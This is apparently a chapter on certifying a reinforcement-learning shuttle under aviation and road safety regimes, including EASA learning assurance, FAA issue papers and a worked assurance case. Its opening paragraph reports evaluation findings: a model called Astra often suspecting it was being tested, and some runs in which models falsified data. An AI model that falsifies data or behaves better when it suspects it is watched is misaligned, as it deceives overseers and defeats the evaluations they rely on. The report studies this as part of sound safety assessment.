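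In all the simulated tests, unlike the shuttle's, a language model may recognise that it is being tested. AISI found that Astra often considered this possibility, but AISI could not yet tell how much it affected the model's actions. The true failure rate would be lower than the measured one if Astra attacked only targets it believed were simulated, and higher if it behaved well because it suspected a test. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Astra mentioned being evaluated in its reasoning in 41% to 51% of samples in Apollo's tests, depending on the reasoning effort. Apollo therefore does not regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about the model.

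## Presenting the evidence to a certifier

The shuttle's designers can now show a certifier a failure rate, a record of the failures they found and repaired, and a run-time monitor. The certifier will also want to know whether the tests used the software that will go into service, whether they covered the conditions on the route, and who will notice if those conditions change.

### What an approval body asks for

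The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) set out such questions for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026. Aviation rules don't apply to a road shuttle, but EASA has worked out in some detail how to approve trained networks, so its questions are a useful model. The last column applies them to the shuttle.

| Subject | What EASA suggests asking | What the shuttle's designers would have to supply |
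|---|---|---|
| Intended function | What is the system for, where are its limits, and what should nobody use it for? | the streets, speeds, weather and light in which the shuttle may drive |
| Data and training | How did the developers choose and protect their data, and are the data representative? | records of the simulator, the reward and the adversary |
| Verification | Does the evidence cover normal, abnormal and extreme conditions? | random driving, searches for failures, attacks by new adversaries |
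| Human role | Who can override the system, and is that realistic? | a plan for a vehicle with no driver |
| Operation | How will the operator detect worse performance, changed conditions and attacks? | logs of hard braking and of every action by the monitor |
| Access | What can the authority examine for itself? | the network's weights, the test logs and the simulator |

EASA wants the amount of evidence to depend on the risk and on how much people rely on the system. Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* points out that certifiers also look at what happens when something goes wrong, such as a sensor sending bad data.

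Developers of ordinary aircraft software trace each function to a written requirement and measure how much of the program their tests have run. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain why neither check works on a neural network. Nobody can say which requirement a particular weight serves, and a single test case can achieve 100% coverage because every neuron takes some part in processing every input.

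EASA's approach is "learning assurance", which means planned steps to find and correct errors in the learning process until the network meets its requirements. *CoDANN II* (2021), a joint report by EASA and Daedalean, a company that develops neural networks for aircraft, arranges these steps in a W. Developers first write the network's requirements, prepare the data, train the network and verify the training. They then put the network on the computer that will run it, verify it again there, and check it against the requirements of the whole system.

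### EASA's proposals

The table shows how far EASA had got by September 2026.

| Document | Date | Learning methods | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept paper, Issue 02 | March 2024 | machine learning, mainly supervised | guidance, not binding |
| First proposed rules, NPA 2025-07 | 10 November 2025 | supervised and unsupervised | comments closed in March 2026, EASA's responses pending |
| Concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | 3 June 2026 | adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI | comments closed on 12 August 2026 |
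| Second proposed rules | planned for 2026 | will apply the general rules to each area of aviation | still to come on 10 September 2026 |

In supervised learning, a network learns from examples with known answers, while in unsupervised learning it looks for patterns without known answers. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the first proposed rules leave reinforcement learning for a later extension. These rules cover only systems that assist people or work alongside them. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* describes where both sets of rules stood in September.

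EASA's plan for the rules, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, lists 17 sets of aviation regulations to amend, from airworthiness to ground handling.

In the meantime, EASA handles applications case by case, based on its concept papers. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the agency will at first accept only networks trained by supervised learning before they enter service, and none that need the two highest levels of development rigour, A and B. A reinforcement learning agent in a safety-critical role would fail both conditions. A developer also can't obtain a lower level just because the network is a small part of a larger system.

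EASA (2026) describes Proposed Issue 03 as the last concept paper planned under its current roadmap. The paper covers reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", where the person responsible may be far away or absent. A shuttle with nobody at the controls would be an example of the latter.

mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blogger's account of the opening chapters, describes the reasoning behind it. EASA accepts that nobody can check every behaviour of a learning system, and aims to keep the uncertainty within bounds. Developers describe precisely the conditions that the system can handle, which they call its operational design domain. They can't trace an output to a written rule, but they can show that it arose within those conditions.

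Three of the ideas that mefby describes bear on the shuttle:

- **Delegated oversight.** An independent system does the job of a watchful human. The shuttle's run-time monitor does part of this job.
- **Shadow operations.** The system runs in real conditions to collect data. The shuttle's agent could ride along with a human driver and propose actions that nobody carries out. This would show what the agent does in real light and traffic. It wouldn't show whether the agent would have crashed, because the driver's actions determine what happens next.
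- **Net safety benefit.** A system that demonstrably makes operations safer overall may qualify for a level of rigour one step lower. EASA would not allow this for the most catastrophic failures, and a fixed minimum would remain.

Issue 03 is still a proposal, and even a final version would not be binding. It matters for reinforcement learning mainly because a European aviation authority has begun to write down what it would expect. Earlier, *Certification of Reinforcement Learning Applications for Air Transport* had found no adequate way for a reinforcement learning agent to comply with aviation rules.

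### Training records for an agent that makes its own data

Learning assurance began with networks that learn from a fixed collection of examples, which an inspector can sample and check. A reinforcement learning agent instead generates its own examples. It encounters different situations whenever its policy changes, so two training runs in the same simulator can produce quite different data. The shuttle's certifier would have to examine the simulator, the reward and the adversary that shaped those data.

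A certifier could fairly ask why training the repaired shuttle agent on its current reward should be expected to bring it down to its target collision rate. The agent loses 1,000 points for each collision, but reaching the target would raise its average reward by only a thousandth of a point, and a slightly smoother ride could easily raise it more.

The designers should record what the adversary could control, how strong it was, and what share of the training it supplied. They should also keep the scenes they excluded as impossible to survive, since excluding a survivable scene by mistake would hide a real weakness.

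Bezzecchi and colleagues describe several numbered objectives from EASA's concept papers. EASA wrote them with supervised learning in mind, so the last column is only a plausible translation.

| Objective | What EASA expects | What it could mean for the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| DM-07, DM-08 | defined data quality, and data checked against it | comparing simulated traffic and weather with those on the route |
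| LM-02, LM-05 | performance measures, checked on independent data | a failure rate from driving that played no part in training |
| LM-03 | a qualified training environment, if the developer claims credit for it | a qualified simulator, or no such claim |
| LM-04 | numerical limits on how much worse the network may do on new inputs | a bound on the failure rate |
| LM-06 | no loss of performance when the network moves to its final computer | replaying the same sensor data on both computers |

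LM-03 matters most for adversarial training. If the designers argue that their training reliably produces a safe agent, they need to qualify the tools they trained it with. EASA prefers developers to rely on the training environment as little as possible and to concentrate on the fixed network that goes into service. Designers who follow this preference would present adversarial training as how they arrived at the policy, and base their safety claim on tests of that policy.

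A bound for LM-04 can be valid and still be useless. Hoeffding's inequality, a general statistical result, limits how far the true failure rate can exceed the measured one. At 95% confidence, after n independent episodes, the difference is at most

√(ln 20 / 2n)

After a million episodes without a failure, this method gives an upper limit of 0.12% on the failure rate. The 3/n formula gives 3 in a million for the same test, which is about 400 times lower but still 1,800 times the shuttle's target. Both methods also assume that the test episodes come from the operating distribution, so neither accounts for differences between the simulator and the street.

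EASA's conference paper also suggests a sensible rule for AI-based tools: a tool needs qualification if people rely on its output unchecked, but may not if they independently verify everything it produces. A failure predictor that proposes situations to test would probably not need qualification, because the designers then run the agent in those situations and observe the result. It would need qualification if they used its low scores as a reason to leave situations untested.

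*Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process* (Senczyszyn, 2025) gives an example of how training on failures can fit into a qualification process. An agent had to keep a minimum separation and did so in all the baseline tests. Its success rate fell to 90% with a new type of obstacle and to 55% in heavy wind. After wind was added to the training, the success rate in heavy wind rose to 95%. The process also turned the failures into specific safety requirements that a certifier can check. But an agent that fails in 5% of windy runs would still need a limit on the wind in which it may operate.

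### The American approach and the joint standard

The FAA started from individual projects instead of general rules. An applicant proposes how to show that a particular system is safe, and the FAA records the agreed method in an "issue paper". Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an issue paper for a small Collins Aerospace neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins, where Cofer works, deliberately chose a function with little effect on safety (level D). It submitted the network's design and operating limits, the training data and procedure, and test results. The FAA did not relax its demands even though the network was only one part of the software.

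The FAA distinguishes "learned" systems, whose weights stay fixed, from "learning" systems, which keep changing in service. Its first approvals will cover only learned systems. The shuttle's fixed policy would meet that condition, but a policy that kept training on each day's near misses would not.

The FAA expects applicants to write requirements for six properties of a trained network:

- how closely its outputs match the expected ones
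- how it behaves inside and outside its operating domain
- its expected error in use
- the statistical confidence in its results
- how much its output changes when an input changes slightly
- whether the data cover all valid inputs

The expected error is the closest to a failure rate, and robustness to altered measurements comes under the fifth. Redwood Research's text filter showed that neither can replace the other.

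Both authorities are helping to develop a joint standard, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. Its first edition was due in mid-2026. The draft that Bezzecchi and colleagues describe covers only levels C and D, because the working group had not agreed on guidance for A and B. EASA worried that the standard would come too late for its own rules, while the FAA thought the draft focused too much on the development process and too little on the finished network.

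The FAA's objection is especially strong for reinforcement learning. The reliability of Uesato and colleagues' humanoid agents rose and fell during training, and even a perfect record of training would not have shown which version to use. Still, tests alone can't show that the finished network meets the strictest targets, so a certifier has reason to want both the training record and the tests.

### Road vehicles, industry and the AI Act

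Two documents outside aviation come close to covering the shuttle. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, calls for a safety case from developers, which is an argument with evidence that the product is acceptably safe. It lists what the argument must address but sets no failure rate. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, deals with AI in road vehicles and builds on ISO 26262, which covers equipment failures, and ISO 21448, which covers mishandled situations. Adversarial training is not sufficient proof of safety under either document. The limits of IEC 61508 still apply in factories.

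The EU's AI Act has been in force since August 2024. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be suitably accurate, robust and secure throughout their life. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness, and it requires measures, where appropriate, against inputs designed to make a model fail. Adversarial training and a run-time monitor could both be such measures. The article sets no numerical limit, so complying with it doesn't guarantee that the shuttle meets its target.

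A change to the law that began with the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) has postponed these duties. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amended law took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The Act applies to aircraft and road vehicles only indirectly, through their own safety laws. Article 108 deals with aviation, and EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The corresponding duties for the shuttle would come through the EU's vehicle approval rules.

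### Approvals so far

The most advanced certification cases in civil aviation are quite different from that of a reinforcement learning agent in a safety-critical role. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA's first formal approvals of machine learning by the end of 2025. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois names systems that warn pilots of a runway overrun as the likely first candidates, followed by systems that detect other aircraft. EASA's initial conditions require such systems to use supervised learning. The FAA's agreement with Collins concerns a network whose advice the pilot can ignore.

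*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* is a teaching example of an assurance case involving a reinforcement learning agent. The agent trains in a simulator, and its policy is then fixed for a trial with live traffic data. It never communicates with pilots, and a human controller decides on every clearance. The safety argument can therefore rely heavily on the controller, although EASA warns that having a human in the loop is not enough by itself.

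None of these cases is an approval of a reinforcement learning agent for a safety-critical function. Such an approval may exist in another sector, but the shuttle's designers can't use any of these cases as a precedent.

### An assurance case for the shuttle

An assurance case starts with a claim about the whole system and divides it into smaller claims until each has its own evidence. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS, a University of York method for assuring machine learning, to reinforcement learning agents. Its example is a wheeled vehicle that must reach a goal without colliding. Developers repeat the process, which suits a policy that changes after every search for failures.

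The top claim for the shuttle is that it has at most two collisions in 10 million hours on its stated route and in stated conditions. The designers allow one of these to come from the equipment. They divide the other equally between emergencies that the monitor misses and collisions caused by sharp braking by the monitor, so each may account for one collision in 20 million hours.

| Claim | Evidence | State of the evidence |
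|---|---|---|
| 1. The equipment causes at most one collision in 10 million hours | component records, fault tree | established methods exist |
| 2. The agent causes at most one emergency in 10,000 hours | 200 days of ordinary fleet driving | within reach |
| 3. The monitor misses at most 1 in 2,000 emergencies | 6,000 staged emergencies without a miss | within reach |
| 4. The monitor brakes sharply at most once in 4,000 hours | the same 200 days | within reach |
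| 5. At most 1 in 5,000 sharp stops causes a collision | 15,000 stops in traffic without a collision, or accident records | unsupported |
| 6. The staged emergencies resemble the real ones | analysis of shared causes, reviews of real emergencies | unsupported |
| 7. The route and traffic stay as described | inspections, limits on use, monitoring in service | unsupported |
| 8. Deliberate attacks are rare enough | security analysis, attacks by independent testers | unsupported |
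| 9. The software in service is the version tested | fixed weights, checks on each vehicle | within reach |

The numbers multiply as in a fault tree. An emergency occurs once in 10,000 hours, and the monitor misses 1 in 2,000 emergencies, which gives one collision in 20 million hours. A sharp stop occurs once in 4,000 hours, and 1 in 5,000 sharp stops ends in a collision, which gives the same rate.

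Claim 2 is deliberately weaker than the agent's true record. The repaired agent causes 6 emergencies in 100,000 hours, so the fleet should have about 12 in 200 days. If 12 are observed, the 95% upper limit is 9.7 in 100,000 hours, just within the claim. The same 200 days of driving support claim 4 if the monitor brakes sharply no more than 38 times, including the 12 necessary stops. Someone has to review each stop to decide whether it was necessary.

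The monitor can pass the tests for claim 3 only if it also keeps the shuttle slow beside parked vehicles, because braking alone would not stop the shuttle in time if someone stepped out just ahead.

Claims 2 to 5 are statistical, and each test has up to a 5% chance of passing a system that doesn't meet the claim, so the chance of wrongly accepting at least one of the four can be as high as 20%. To reduce that chance to 5%, the designers could run each test at 98.75% confidence, which would raise the number of staged emergencies from 6,000 to about 8,800.

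Adversarial training helps make claim 2 true, because the wet-road repair is why emergencies are now so rare, but the evidence for the claim is still the 200 days of driving. The training records and later attacks are more useful for claims 6 and 8, because they show which weaknesses the designers looked for and how hard they looked. If the designers retrain the agent, they need new evidence for claims 2 and 4, and they have to check whether the staged emergencies still match the ones the retrained agent causes.

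Claim 6 is the weakest part of the argument. If the fleet completes its 200 days without a collision, the 3/n formula rules out a rate above 1.5 collisions per 100,000 hours. That limit is still 150 times the rate allowed for the agent and monitor together, so meeting the target depends on the argument that no common situation defeats both systems. The designers can support that argument with different sensors and separate brakes, but driving records can't confirm it within any reasonable time.

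A certifier could respond by narrowing the operating domain, for example to streets where parking is forbidden. That makes claim 7 more important. In the shuttle example, 1% of episodes involve parked vehicles in poor light, and someone steps out in front of the shuttle in one of every 10,000 of those. Without the monitor, the agent would meet its target only if it encountered an illegally parked vehicle in poor light at most once in 60,000 episodes, or 1,000 hours. The whole fleet drives that many hours in a day, so encountering one delivery van parked at dusk each day would reach the limit.
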